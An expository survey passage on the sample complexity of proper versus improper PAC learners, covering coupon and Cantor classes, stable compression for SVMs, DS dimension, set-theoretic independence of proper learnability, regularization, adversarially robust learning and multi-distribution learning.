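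The reason is that an ERM's errors can carry only limited information about its training set. If the vote fails on a removed example, at least half of the ERMs trained without that example err on it, while every ERM trained with it labels it correctly. An ERM's errors on such examples therefore indicate which of them its training set lacked. A training set can include or omit q such examples in 2^q ways, but a class of VC dimension d can produce only about (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on them. Once q exceeds a fixed multiple of d, there are too few patterns to convey which examples were omitted.

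### When a proper learner can use the vote

All these learners are improper because the majority vote may lie outside the class. Bousquet and colleagues asked when some member of the class can replace the vote, and their answer uses three related numbers.

The dual Helly number is the smallest k such that every set of labeled points that no hypothesis in H fits has a subset of at most k points that no hypothesis in H fits. So k examples are always enough to prove that H cannot fit a labeling. The name comes from a theorem Eduard Helly published in 1923, which says that if finitely many convex sets in the plane have no point in common, then some three or fewer of them have no point in common. In the coupon class, no hypothesis labels all n+1 points 1, but for any n of the points, some hypothesis labels them all 1. The dual Helly number is therefore n+1.

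The hollow star number is the largest k for which some labeling of k points fits no member of H, but changing any single label makes it fit some member. It differs from the star number only in that no member of H may fit the original labeling. In the coupon class, the labeling with 1 everywhere has this property, so the hollow star number is also n+1.

The projection number is the smallest k, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of members of H, some member of H agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than 1/k of the collection dissents. For thresholds it is 2, since their majority is always a threshold. For intervals, including the empty one, it is 3. The intervals from 0 to 2, from 4 to 6 and from 0 to 6 show why 2 is too small, since their majority is not an interval. One third of them dissents at every point between 0 and 6, so with k = 3 the chosen interval does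 not have to agree with the majority there.

The hollow star number is never larger than the projection number, which is never larger than the dual Helly number. All three are equal if the dual Helly number is finite, as it is whenever the class or its domain is finite. They can differ when an infinite class doesn't contain all of its limits. For example, none of the engineer's thresholds labels the whole line 1, but for any finite set of points labeled 1, some threshold fits them all. No finite set of examples therefore rules out that labeling, so the dual Helly number is infinite, while the other two are 2.

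With k standing for the projection number, Bousquet and colleagues gave a proper learner that needs at most order

k²(d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. If k is finite, the factor log(1/ε) is gone. Their algorithm follows Hanneke's, with k+1 voters instead of three:

1. Set aside half of the data, and draw k+1 random subsamples from the other half.
2. For each subsample, run the same algorithm recursively on the half set aside, requiring the result to fit that subsample.
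3. Return a member of H that agrees with the majority of the k+1 results wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent.

The last step works because there are k+1 voters. Where only one voter errs, the majority is right and the dissent is 1/(k+1), which is less than 1/k, so the returned hypothesis is right too. It can err only where at least two voters err, as with an ordinary vote. There are about k²/2 pairs of voters, which accounts for the factor k² in the bound. The returned hypothesis may misclassify some training examples, so the algorithm is not an ERM. A variant that always fits the data adds another factor of k to the bound.

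For the lower bound, Bousquet and colleagues found a coupon problem inside every hollow star. Take a labeling of k points that fits no member but is one change away from fitting. The target is the member that disagrees with the labeling at one secret point, and the distribution avoids that point. The labeling itself would be a perfect answer, but a proper learner may not return it and has to find the secret point by elimination. If the hollow star number k is finite, every proper learner therefore needs at least order

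(d + log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples once ε is at most 1/k. If it is infinite, then at arbitrarily small values of ε every proper learner needs at least order log(1/ε)/ε.

A single coupon class on n points has a finite hollow star number, so its logarithmic factor stops growing at log n as ε shrinks. Joining coupon problems of every size from three points upward, each on its own set of points, gives a class whose logarithmic factor keeps growing. Each hypothesis labels one point 0 and the rest 1 in a single set, and labels every point in the other sets 0. This class has VC dimension 2 but an infinite hollow star number.

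| Class | VC dimension | Hollow star number | Projection number | Must a proper learner pay a logarithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon class on n+1 points | 1 | n+1 | n+1 | Yes, up to log n |
| The same class with the rule "always 1" added | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Joined coupon classes of every size | 2 | Infinite | Infinite | Yes |
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| All intervals, including the empty one | 2 | 3 | 3 | No |
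| Halfspaces with r inputs | r+1 | r+2 | r+2 | No |
| Rules that label exactly one natural number 1 | 1 | 2 | Infinite | No |

### Halfspaces and support vector machines

A triangle shows why the numbers for halfspaces are r+2. In the plane, where r is 2, if the three corners are labeled 1 and the center 0, no line separates the two labels, but some line does after any one of the four labels is changed. Because these numbers are finite, the projection algorithm learns halfspaces without a factor of log(1/ε), but its bound grows faster than the cube of the dimension. Bousquet and colleagues proved a much better bound for the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that returns the separating halfspace with the widest margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples).

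They proved that with r inputs the SVM needs order (r + log(1/δ))/ε examples, which is optimal among all learners, proper or improper. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised the question in their 1974 book, and Chervonenkis later wrote that the corresponding bound on the expected error dated from 1966. Before 2020, nobody had proved a proper learner optimal for halfspaces. The SVM is also fast, so in the realizable case, requiring the learner to return a halfspace increases the running time and the number of examples by at most constant factors.

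The proof uses the fact that a few examples determine the SVM's output. A sample compression scheme keeps a small part of the data and reconstructs from it a rule that fits all the data. The scheme is stable if deleting an example it did not keep never changes which examples it keeps. The SVM amounts to a stable scheme that keeps at most ℓ = r+1 examples.

Split the m examples into 2ℓ blocks. The kept examples lie in at most ℓ of them, so choose ℓ blocks that contain them all. By stability, training on those blocks alone gives the same halfspace as training on everything. The other half of the data then serves as a fresh test, which the halfspace passes without an error. A halfspace with error above ε would pass such a test with probability of about e^(−εm/2), and there are at most 4^ℓ ways to choose the blocks. The exact result is that with probability at least 1−δ, the error is less than

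2(ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2ℓ)

With 10 inputs, 817 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 99% confidence. The number of block choices does not depend on m, so the bound has no logarithm of m or 1/ε. For an unstable scheme, the proof would have to account for every choice of ℓ examples out of m, and the bound would include the logarithm again. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) applies the same bound to other problems, including the SVM's error when the data have a wide margin.

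The argument also covers classes that contain the intersection of any two of their members, such as axis-aligned rectangles together with the empty set. For these classes, the closure algorithm returns the smallest member that contains every positive example. Four examples fix the sides of the smallest rectangle, and deleting any other example leaves it unchanged. The scheme is therefore stable with ℓ = 4, and 415 examples give the same guarantee. Several authors had already proved the closure algorithm optimal, but with larger constants.

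Every maximum class has an optimal proper learner, which was a new result. A class is maximum if it labels every finite set of points in as many ways as its VC dimension allows. One example is the class of all rules that assign the label 1 to at most d points. For this class, a proper learner can return the rule that assigns 1 to exactly the positive examples it has seen, and it needs to keep only those examples. The result holds for all maximum classes because every maximum class of VC dimension d has a proper stable scheme that keeps at most d examples.

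### One missing function

The class of singletons shows how sensitive these results are to small changes. Each rule in the class labels a single natural number as 1 and all others as 0. This is the coupon class on an infinite domain with the labels swapped. Its hollow star number is 2, but its projection number is infinite. A majority vote of many singletons labels every number as 0, with very few dissenting votes at any number, but no singleton labels every number as 0.

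The upper bound of Bousquet and colleagues is therefore useless here, and the error of a badly chosen ERM does include the logarithmic factor. According to Hanneke and Xu, the factor remains even if the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows. The error of a bad ERM for singletons falls only at the rate log(m)/m, compared with 1/m for thresholds on the natural numbers.

An optimal proper learner nevertheless exists. If it has seen a number labeled 1, it returns the singleton for that number. Otherwise it returns the singleton for the number just above the largest one in the sample. It needs to keep only one example, either the positive one or the largest, and deleting any other doesn't change its output. The bound for stable schemes then shows that order log(1/δ)/ε examples suffice.

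On the natural numbers, the learner can always place its single 1 beyond every point it has seen. This fails on n+1 points, because a sample that contains the highest-numbered point leaves no point beyond it. The coupon distribution turns this into error by giving every wrong choice a probability of 1/n.

Someone free to choose the hypothesis class can also sometimes remove the logarithmic factor by adding a single missing function, without giving up properness. If the class of singletons includes the rule that labels everything 0, all three numbers are 2, and a proper learner can return that rule until it sees a 1. Adding the rule "always 1" to the coupon class makes the improper learner from the earlier example proper, so 6n examples are enough for proper learning.

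### "Proper learners" in later papers

Several later papers describe the logarithmic factor as unavoidable for proper learners in general. Aden-Ali and colleagues write that "all proper learners fail to achieve the optimal error bound". Hanneke and Xu call the rate with the logarithm the best any proper learner can achieve, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) describes the ERM bound as optimal for proper learners.

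These statements are correct only for the worst class. For every d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which every proper learner needs the logarithmic factor. For halfspaces, rectangles, thresholds and maximum classes, some proper learner avoids it. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) is more careful, saying that the situation for proper learning is "much more complicated" and that the logarithm provably remains for some classes.

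Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, used a single class to refute a conjecture by Steinke and Zakynthinou. The conjecture was that every class of VC dimension d has an accurate proper learner whose output reveals only order d of information about which examples it trained on. If this were true, Steinke and Zakynthinou's own generalization bound would give that learner an expected error of order d/m. With δ fixed, the number of examples needed would then grow only like 1/ε, but proper learners for this class need log(1/ε)/ε. Haghifam and colleagues concluded that no bound on the information revealed that depends only on d can hold for all classes. They left open whether the conjecture holds for the classes in which a proper learner can achieve an expected error of order d/m.

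### Narrowing the gap since 2020

Bousquet and colleagues left a wide gap between their general bounds. The upper bound contains k² log k, where k is the projection number, while the lower bound contains only the logarithm of the hollow star number. For singletons, the lower bound is accurate and the upper bound is infinite. They asked whether the hollow star number determines the sample complexity of proper learning for every class.

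Hanneke and Shaeiri reduced the upper bound in 2026 to order

(k d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

They train an ERM on every subset of the data, as in their vote, and then return a member of H that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the ERMs disagree with it. If this member errs on an example that the learner did not train on, at least 1/k of the ERMs err on it too. The information argument works with this smaller fraction but introduces a factor of k log k. The argument doesn't add up the errors of pairs of ERMs, so the factor k² disappears.

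For halfspaces with 10 inputs, k is 12. Ignoring constants and the confidence term, the 2020 bound for the projection algorithm improves on the bound for an arbitrary ERM only when ε is below about 10^(−155). For the 2026 bound, the threshold is about 10^(−13). Neither bound is useful in practice for halfspaces, where the SVM is already optimal. The 2026 bound helps with classes that have a small projection number and no known stable scheme.

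*Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) proves that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme that always reconstructs a member of the class and has total size at most 2^O(d), counting both the examples it keeps and some extra bits. This applies even to classes on which every proper learner needs the logarithm. The two results are consistent because the general error bound for compression schemes contains the logarithm, and only stable schemes are known to avoid it. Bousquet and colleagues had already observed that a class with an infinite hollow star number has no proper stable scheme of bounded size.

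The coupon class has a simple but unstable scheme. Number the points from 1 to n+1. If the sample contains an example labeled 0, the scheme keeps it. Otherwise, the scheme finds the lowest-numbered point missing from the sample, keeps the example just before it (or nothing, if point 1 is missing), and reconstructs the hypothesis that labels the missing point 0. The scheme keeps at most one example and always returns a member of the class that fits the data. But in the second case, deleting an example numbered below the kept one creates a new lowest missing point, so the scheme returns a different hypothesis.

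## Many labels: classes that only an improper learner can learn

With two labels, a proper learner loses at most a logarithmic factor, because ERM learns every class that any learner can learn. This no longer holds when there are many labels, as in recognizing words or faces. If the number of labels is unlimited, an improper learner can easily learn some classes that no proper learner can learn.

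### Labels that name a set

The example in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* uses sets of points as labels. On a domain of 100 points, the class contains a rule h_A for every set A of 50 points. The rule gives each point in A the label "A" and every other point a star. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz call the version with sets of every size the first Cantor class, because it resembles the construction in Cantor's proof that a set has more subsets than elements.

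Suppose the target is h_A and the data are uniform on the 50 points outside A, so every example has a star. After the learner sees 10 distinct points, A could still be any 50 of the other 90. A proper learner must return h_B for some set B of 50 points, and its best choice is to take B from the 90 unseen points. Of those 90, 40 are outside A, so B contains on average 50 × 40/90 ≈ 22 of them. On each of these, h_B predicts a name when the correct label is a star. Each has probability 1/50, so the expected error is about 44%. The rule "star everywhere" makes no errors on this distribution, but it is outside the class because every hypothesis in the class predicts a name on 50 points.

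The proper learner improves slowly with more data. Its expected error is still 17% after it has seen 40 distinct points, and falls below 5% only after 48 of the 50 points, which takes about 150 draws. On a domain of a million points, reaching the same accuracy takes about 1.5 million draws.

An improper learner can predict "star everywhere" until it sees a name, then return the rule with that name. As with the improper learner for the coupon class, its error exceeds ε with probability at most e^(−εm). 93 examples are therefore enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution or domain size.

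In general, for a domain of d points, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the improper learner needs at most order log(1/δ)/ε examples, while every proper learner needs at least order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

The factor 1/ε in the lower bound comes from a distribution that puts probability 1−16ε on one point outside A and spreads the rest over the other points outside A, so most draws repeat the same uninformative example.

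Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz join domains of every even size to make proper learning impossible. Each rule in the joined class names half of one domain and gives every point in the other domains a star. This construction has a gap, because a proper learner whose sample contains only stars can return a rule that names half of some domain larger than any in the sample, much as the singleton learner placed its 1 beyond every number in its sample.

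To repair the proof, let each rule select half of every domain, and let its label list all of those halves. One such label still identifies the whole target, so the improper learner needs no more examples than before. A proper learner now has to select half of whichever domain the data come from, and for any given number of examples, it fails on some large enough domain. The joined class is therefore learnable, but not by any proper learner.

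### Why two labels are not enough

The class on 100 points has about 10^29 rules. A single named label identifies one of them, so it carries about 96 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a binary label.

Suppose we replace every name with a 1 and every star with a 0. The learner can then infer from a label of 1 only that one point belongs to A. The class can label any 50 of the points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is 50, and improper learners now also need order 50/ε examples. This removes the large gap between proper and improper learning.

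One binary label can still reveal the target in some classes. In the coupon class, a label of 0 does so, because each hypothesis assigns 0 to a different point. But if every label of 1 identifies its hypothesis, the sets that the hypotheses label 1 must be disjoint. At most 20 of them can then have probability of 5% or more, so most wrong guesses add little error. In the Cantor class, the named sets overlap heavily, so almost every wrong guess can add a lot of error.

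The graph dimension measures this danger for ERM. It is the largest number of points on which members of H can agree and disagree with some fixed labeling in every pattern. With two labels, it equals the VC dimension. For the class on 100 points, it is 50, because members can agree and disagree with "star everywhere" in every pattern on any 50 points. An ERM that chooses badly needs a number of examples at least proportional to the graph dimension, even when another learner needs far fewer.

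The choice of ERM therefore matters much more than with two labels. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2015), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM Principle*, found classes that some ERMs learn with fewer examples than others. One is the full Cantor class, which contains the rule "star everywhere". An ERM that returns this rule after seeing only stars needs few examples. Another ERM could return the rule that names every unseen point, which also fits the data but may be wrong almost everywhere.

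When the number of labels k is fixed, however, any ERM learns every learnable class. The graph dimension is at most 5 log k times the Natarajan dimension, an older measure that gives a lower bound on the number of examples any learner needs. The advantage of improper learning is therefore at most logarithmic in k and 1/ε. The Cantor example nearly reaches this limit, since it uses up to 2^d + 1 labels to produce a gap proportional to d.

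Many practical classes also have good proper learners. A multiclass linear classifier computes a score for each label from a shared list of weights and predicts the label with the highest score. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz show that for some of these classes, a bad ERM needs more examples than a good one, by a factor of the logarithm of the number of labels. They also give an efficient ERM that avoids this factor for every class of this type. It finds the shortest vector in a convex set built from the examples and uses that vector as the weights, so its output is an ordinary linear classifier.

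### An improper learner for every learnable class

The star-everywhere rule depends on the structure of the Cantor class. The one-inclusion algorithm is a general method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced for two labels in 1988, and that Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues extended to many labels in 2006. It takes m−1 labeled examples and one new point, and predicts the label of the new point as follows:

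1. Ignore the known labels for now, and list every labeling that some member of H gives to the m points.
2. For each point, group together the labelings that agree on all the other points. Each group contains the possibilities that remain if that point's label is hidden.
3. Choose one labeling from each group as the prediction for that group. Make the choices so that no labeling belongs to many groups that chose a different one.
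4. Find the group that matches the m−1 known labels, and predict the label that its chosen labeling gives to the new point.

Suppose the algorithm chose a different labeling for k of the groups that contain the target's labeling. If we hide each of the m labels in turn, the algorithm makes exactly k mistakes. Since the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the new point is equally likely to be any of the m points. The algorithm's expected error is therefore at most the largest such k divided by m.

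In the earlier example of the Cantor class on 100 points, suppose 10 points have been seen and one is new. If the new point's label is hidden and the other 10 labels are stars, the group contains the all-star labeling and many labelings that name only the new point. The algorithm can choose the all-star labeling in every such group, which gives the "star everywhere" rule without having it built in. A labeling that names one point then loses only in the group where that point's label is hidden. A labeling that names two or more points never loses, because at least one name stays visible and identifies the labeling. So k is at most 1, and the expected error is at most 1/11.

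The algorithm makes a separate choice for each new point, so its predictions need not come from any single member of H. It is also very slow if implemented directly, because in this example it would have to list about 10^29 labelings.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that no learner can achieve less than half of this algorithm's error bound when it has to predict one hidden label among m given points. A labeling's degree is the number of groups of two or more labelings that contain it. The algorithm can always keep k at or below the highest average degree of any collection of labelings. The lower bound comes from drawing the target at random from the collection with the highest average degree and hiding the label of a random point. The probability that at least two labelings remain possible is that average degree divided by m, and when this happens the learner guesses wrong at least half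 the time.

They conjectured that this average degree is at most a constant times what is now called the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension. The DS dimension is the largest n for which some n points have a finite collection of labelings from H with the following property: for each labeling in the collection and each of the n points, the collection contains another labeling that differs from the first only at that point. With two labels, such a collection must contain all 2^n labelings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. In the Cantor class the DS dimension is 1, because two labelings that share a name at one point must agree at every other point.

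*A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, and that the Natarajan dimension can't play this role when the number of labels is unlimited. Its learner needed a number of examples that grew like the DS dimension to the power 1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proved the 2014 conjecture and removed the extra factor. A majority vote of one-inclusion predictors, trained on longer and longer initial parts of the sample, needs at most

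9.64 (d + log(2/δ)) / ε

examples for a class of DS dimension d, which is optimal up to the constant. For a class of dimension 1, this gives 1,215 examples for 5% error with 99% confidence, compared with 93 for the special learner of the Cantor class.

### Combining proper learners

In binary classification, a majority vote of a few ERMs removes the logarithmic factor. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2024), in *Understanding Aggregations of Proper Learners in Multiclass Classification*, asked how far this approach extends to many labels. For classes of finite graph dimension d_G, they proved that a majority vote of ERMs needs at most order

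(d_G + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, while a single ERM can need an additional factor of log(1/ε) on d_G. The vote improves the dependence on ε, but the bound still grows with the graph dimension. In the Cantor class, the graph dimension can be arbitrarily large while the DS dimension is 1.

Carefully chosen proper learners can do better on that class. On 100 points, take two rules whose named sets are complementary halves of the domain, then take a second such pair. At every point, two of the four rules predict a star and the other two predict different names. A vote among the four therefore predicts a star everywhere, which no single member of the class does.

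This works because each rule leaves half of the domain unnamed. Asilis and colleagues prevent it by enlarging each named set to d−√d of the d points. With 10,000 points, each rule then assigns a star to only 100 of them. Suppose the data are uniform on those 100 points, and the learner has seen 10 of them. Ten members of the class can together assign stars to at most 1,000 points, which on average include about 9 of the 90 unseen points. A combined predictor that must choose among its members' labels is therefore wrong on more than 80% of the distribution, even if it chooses a star whenever one is available.

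For any fixed numbers of members and examples, the error approaches 100% as the domain grows. Asilis and colleagues obtain a class of DS dimension 1 that no finite combination of proper learners can learn even to constant error. A learner that can return any function can still predict a star everywhere, so this class is no harder for it than the original one.

### Proper learnability can depend on set theory

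Proper learning has no characterization like the DS dimension. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2025) proved in *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* that for some classes, the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) do not determine whether a proper learner exists.

Their proof uses a variant of the Cantor class in which the domain is the real line. Each rule gives a star to finitely many numbers and labels every other number with the rule's name. A learner that sees a name knows the target, so only samples that contain nothing but stars are difficult. A proper learner must then return a rule whose finite set of starred numbers has almost all the probability. The distribution may be spread over any finite number of points, so starring only the numbers in the sample is not enough.

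On the natural numbers, the learner can put a star on every number up to the largest in its sample. This relies on an order in which only finitely many numbers come before any given one, and the real numbers have no such order. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed that a learner can find suitable finite sets exactly when the size of the domain is below ℵ_ω, the first infinite size greater than ℵ_0 (the size of the natural numbers), ℵ_1, ℵ_2 and so on. ZFC does not determine whether the set of real numbers is smaller than ℵ_ω, so it does not determine whether the class is properly learnable. The improper learner needs only about log(1/δ)/ε examples in either case.

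On a domain of size at least ℵ_ω, no proper learner exists for this class. Adding the single rule "star everywhere" makes the class properly learnable, and so does removing all but finitely many rules. Proper learnability is therefore not monotone, since enlarging a class can destroy or restore it. The VC and DS dimensions never decrease when a class grows, and no measure with that property can characterize proper learnability.

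Adding the rule also leaves the class's labelings of every finite set of points unchanged, because for each such set the original class already contains a rule that labels every point in it with a star. Yet only one of the two classes is properly learnable, so any characterization of proper learnability has to use information about the class beyond its labelings of finite sets. These obstacles arise because the learner does not know the input distribution. If it did, some proper learner would do nearly as well as any improper one.

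### What regularization can and cannot learn

Regularization is a common way to choose among hypotheses that fit the data. The designer gives each hypothesis h a score ψ(h) in advance, and the learner returns a consistent hypothesis with the lowest score. This method, called structural risk minimization, is proper, so it fails on the Cantor class. The method would succeed if the hypothesis "star everywhere" were added with the lowest score.

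Asilis, Devic and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that this kind of repair is always possible, meaning that every learnable class is contained in a properly learnable one. They also conjectured that whenever a class has a proper learner, some regularizer also learns it. Together, the conjectures would imply that regularization can learn every learnable class if the designer first adds the right hypotheses.

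Local regularization is more flexible because the score ψ(h, x) may also depend on the new point x. At each point, the learner predicts with the lowest-scoring hypothesis that fits the data, so it can use different hypotheses at different points, which usually makes it improper. It learns the Cantor class if, at every point, the rules that predict a star there get the lowest scores. In 2024 Asilis and colleagues asked whether every learnable class can be learned with some local regularizer.

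*Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners* (Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi, 2025) gave a counterexample for predicting one hidden label among given points. This left the question open for PAC learning, where a single hard point may have almost no probability. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, July 2026) gave a counterexample for PAC learning.

In Hou's class, each input is the full set of results of a tournament in which every player meets every other player once. Each hypothesis corresponds to a pair of players and predicts the winner of their match. An improper learner can predict the one player named as a winner in its examples until a second name appears, which identifies the pair. It needs at most 106 examples to reach an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

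Suppose the target pair is Ann and Bob, and the data are random tournaments in which Ann beats Bob, so every example has the label "Ann". A hypothesis for Ann and another player fits the data only if Ann beat that player in every tournament in the sample, which has probability 2^(−n) after n examples. With about 2^n players, about one of these wrong hypotheses fits the data on average. In a new tournament, the local regularizer considers the matches whose hypotheses fit the data, and it makes an error if it ranks one that Ann lost ahead of all those she won.

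To avoid such errors for every possible target, the regularizer would have to rank each player's wins ahead of that player's losses. This is impossible if Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Cara and Cara beats Ann, because Ann's results require Ann–Bob before Cara–Ann, Cara's require Cara–Ann before Bob–Cara, and Bob's require Bob–Cara before Ann–Bob.

In a random tournament, a quarter of all groups of three players form such a cycle. Hou shows that these conflicts force an expected error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%, for some target. This bound is small, but it holds for arbitrarily large samples because the number of players can grow with the sample size. The class has DS dimension at most 2, so a very low DS dimension does not guarantee that a local regularizer can learn a class.

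The theorem covers only scores fixed before the learner sees any data. *Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a learner can be optimal if its scores may also depend on the unlabeled points in the sample. The one-inclusion algorithm uses the same information when it chooses a labeling for each group. The paper's proof shows that suitable scores exist but does not give a practical way to find them.

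## Stricter goals and restricted data: robustness, several distributions, positive examples and privacy

With two labels, requiring the learner to be proper increases the number of examples it needs by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that it sees both labels and only has to predict well on fresh draws from one distribution. Under a stricter goal or with less informative data, the increase can be much larger, and even a class of VC dimension 1 may have no proper learner.

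### Robustness to altered inputs

An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice. Adversarially robust learning requires the predictor to label all such copies correctly. The learner knows the set U(x) of allowed perturbations of each input x. The robust error of a rule is the probability that, for a fresh example (x, y), the rule gives a label other than y to at least one member of U(x). The training examples are unaltered. Robust ERM returns a member of H with the smallest robust error on those examples. It formalizes adversarial training, a common defense in practice.

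Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner, including robust ERM, fails. Their construction starts from a finite version with 150 inputs, far enough apart to have no perturbations in common. For every choice of 50 of these inputs, the class contains a hypothesis that is weak on exactly those 50, because it labels one perturbed point near each of them 0 and everything else 1. No two hypotheses share a point labeled 0. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1, because labeling two points in all four ways would require two hypotheses that both label the first point 0.

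Suppose the data are uniform on the 100 inputs where the target is not weak. The target then has zero robust error, and every example has the label 1. After the learner sees 40 distinct inputs, the target's weak inputs could be any 50 of the other 110. A proper learner must return a hypothesis with 50 weak inputs, and it does best to choose them from those 110. On average, 50 × 60/110 ≈ 27 of them are among the 100 inputs the data are drawn from, so the expected robust error is about 27%. The arithmetic is similar to that for the Cantor class, but two labels are enough here because the revealing labels lie on perturbed points that never appear in the sample.

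Montasser and colleagues construct a class on 3m inputs and prove that, for any proper learner given m examples, there is a target on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then join such classes for every m, each on its own inputs, and let every hypothesis label the inputs of all the other classes 0. Returning a hypothesis from a larger class doesn't help the learner, because that hypothesis is wrong on every input in the data. The joined class still has VC dimension at most 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn it robustly.

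### Robust learners that vote

On the 150 inputs, labeling everything 1 is a perfect answer, and a majority vote of any three different hypotheses produces it, because no two of them err at the same point. Montasser and colleagues gave a more elaborate vote that works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every choice of perturbations:

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, of order d, to obtain a finite list of classifiers.
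2. Expand each training example into all its perturbations. There may be infinitely many, but the classifiers on the list can label them in only finitely many patterns, so keep one perturbed point for each pattern.
3. Apply boosting. In each round, choose a classifier from the list with a weighted error below 1/3 on the kept points, then give more weight to the points it got wrong.
4. Return a majority vote of a small selection of the chosen classifiers that preserves the majority at every kept point.

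The vote is right on every perturbation of every training example. Few examples determine it, so a compression argument bounds its robust error on new data. The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the largest number of hypotheses for which every pattern of 0s and 1s occurs as their labels at some input. The learner needs at most order

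(d·d*·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable case. For halfspaces, d* is of the same order as d, but it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so the bound can be exponential in d.

Montasser and colleagues suggested that practitioners consider bagging and other ensembles, and asked whether the exponential dependence on d was necessary. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that bagging robust ERMs removes this dependence. A robust ERM rarely errs at any fixed perturbed point, because predicting that point's label is an ordinary learning problem for a class of VC dimension d. But the probability that it errs somewhere in U(x) can still be large, since ERMs trained on different samples may err at different points. A majority vote errs only at points where at least half of the voters err.

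Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same bound with their vote over all subsets of the data. The only change to their counting argument is that, for each removed example on which the vote fails, they fix one perturbation where it fails and count the patterns of errors at these fixed points. They also removed the remaining logarithmic factors from the misspecified case, where the learner uses separate data to choose what share of the votes a label needs.

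| Learner, for fixed δ | Examples, realizable | Examples, misspecified | Calls to robust ERM, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, 2019 | d·d*/ε, with logarithmic factors | d·d*/ε², with logarithmic factors | m^d |
| Bagging, August 2026 | d/ε | d/ε², with logarithmic factors | d* |
| Vote over subsets, September 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² | m(d* + log m), if it samples the subsets |

Ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x, so no learner can improve on the last row's sample bounds by more than a constant factor. In the worst case over classes and perturbations, an improper learner therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

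Robust learning can still require many more voters than ordinary learning. Three ERMs are enough for an optimal vote in ordinary learning, but Montasser constructed classes on which d* − 1 calls to robust ERM are too few. With so few calls, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. This is because, with fewer than d* hypotheses, there can be two points whose correct labels differ even though each hypothesis gives both points the same label. The learner then can't tell the two points apart, however it combines the hypotheses.

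### When a proper learner can be robust

The projection number again gives a sufficient condition. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that if it is finite, their bound for proper learners in the realizable case still holds, whatever the perturbations. It is finite for halfspaces, so they have a proper robust learner.

Limiting the number of perturbations also helps. If each input has at most N, robust ERM needs about d·log(N)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues note that a factor of log N is sometimes unavoidable for proper learners. In the example with 150 inputs, N is about 7 × 10^39 and its natural logarithm is about 92. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, if every value may shift by up to 8 steps either way, the logarithm is about 426,000, which makes the bound far too weak to be useful.

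A third approach relaxes the comparison. The learner must withstand perturbations up to some radius, but it competes with the best member of H against perturbations of a slightly larger radius. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) gave a learner for this setting whose sample size is linear in the VC dimension. They call it "almost proper" because its output is similar to a member of H. Even with this tolerance, some classes of VC dimension 1 have no fully proper learner.

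These counterexamples do not show whether properness harms the networks people train in practice. Adversarial training often yields a much higher robust error on new data than on the training data, where it is low. The theory allows this gap, but other causes could also produce it. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues left open whether specific neural network classes of interest require improper learning.

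### Several distributions at once

Suppose k hospitals want a single diagnostic rule that works well for each hospital's patients. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can draw examples from any of the k distributions, choosing the next distribution based on the examples it has already seen. The learned rule's largest loss over the k distributions must be within ε of the best that a single member of H can achieve, even if the problem is misspecified.

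Zhang and colleagues proved that order (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the output may be a random draw from H. If the output must be one fixed member of H, they proved that, under mild conditions, every learner needs at least order dk/ε² examples on some problem. With d = k = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second bound is 50 times the first.

For example, suppose rule A has an error of 0% at the first hospital and 20% at the second, rule B has the reverse, and rule C has 10% at both, which makes C the best single member. A learner that must return a fixed member has to find C, but a learner that can randomize and has found only A and B can match it by choosing between them at random for each patient, which gives an expected error of 10% at both hospitals.

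The algorithm treats learning as a game in which, each round, one side puts more weight on the distributions with high losses and the other uses ERM to find a member of H that does well on the weighted combination. Each round's hypothesis may do badly on some distribution, but the average over rounds does well on all of them. The learner needs fewer examples because it samples the difficult distributions more often. Requiring a single fixed member of H as the answer removes this saving. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner then needs dk/ε² examples, as many as if it drew order d/ε² from each distribution and compared all members of H on all of them.

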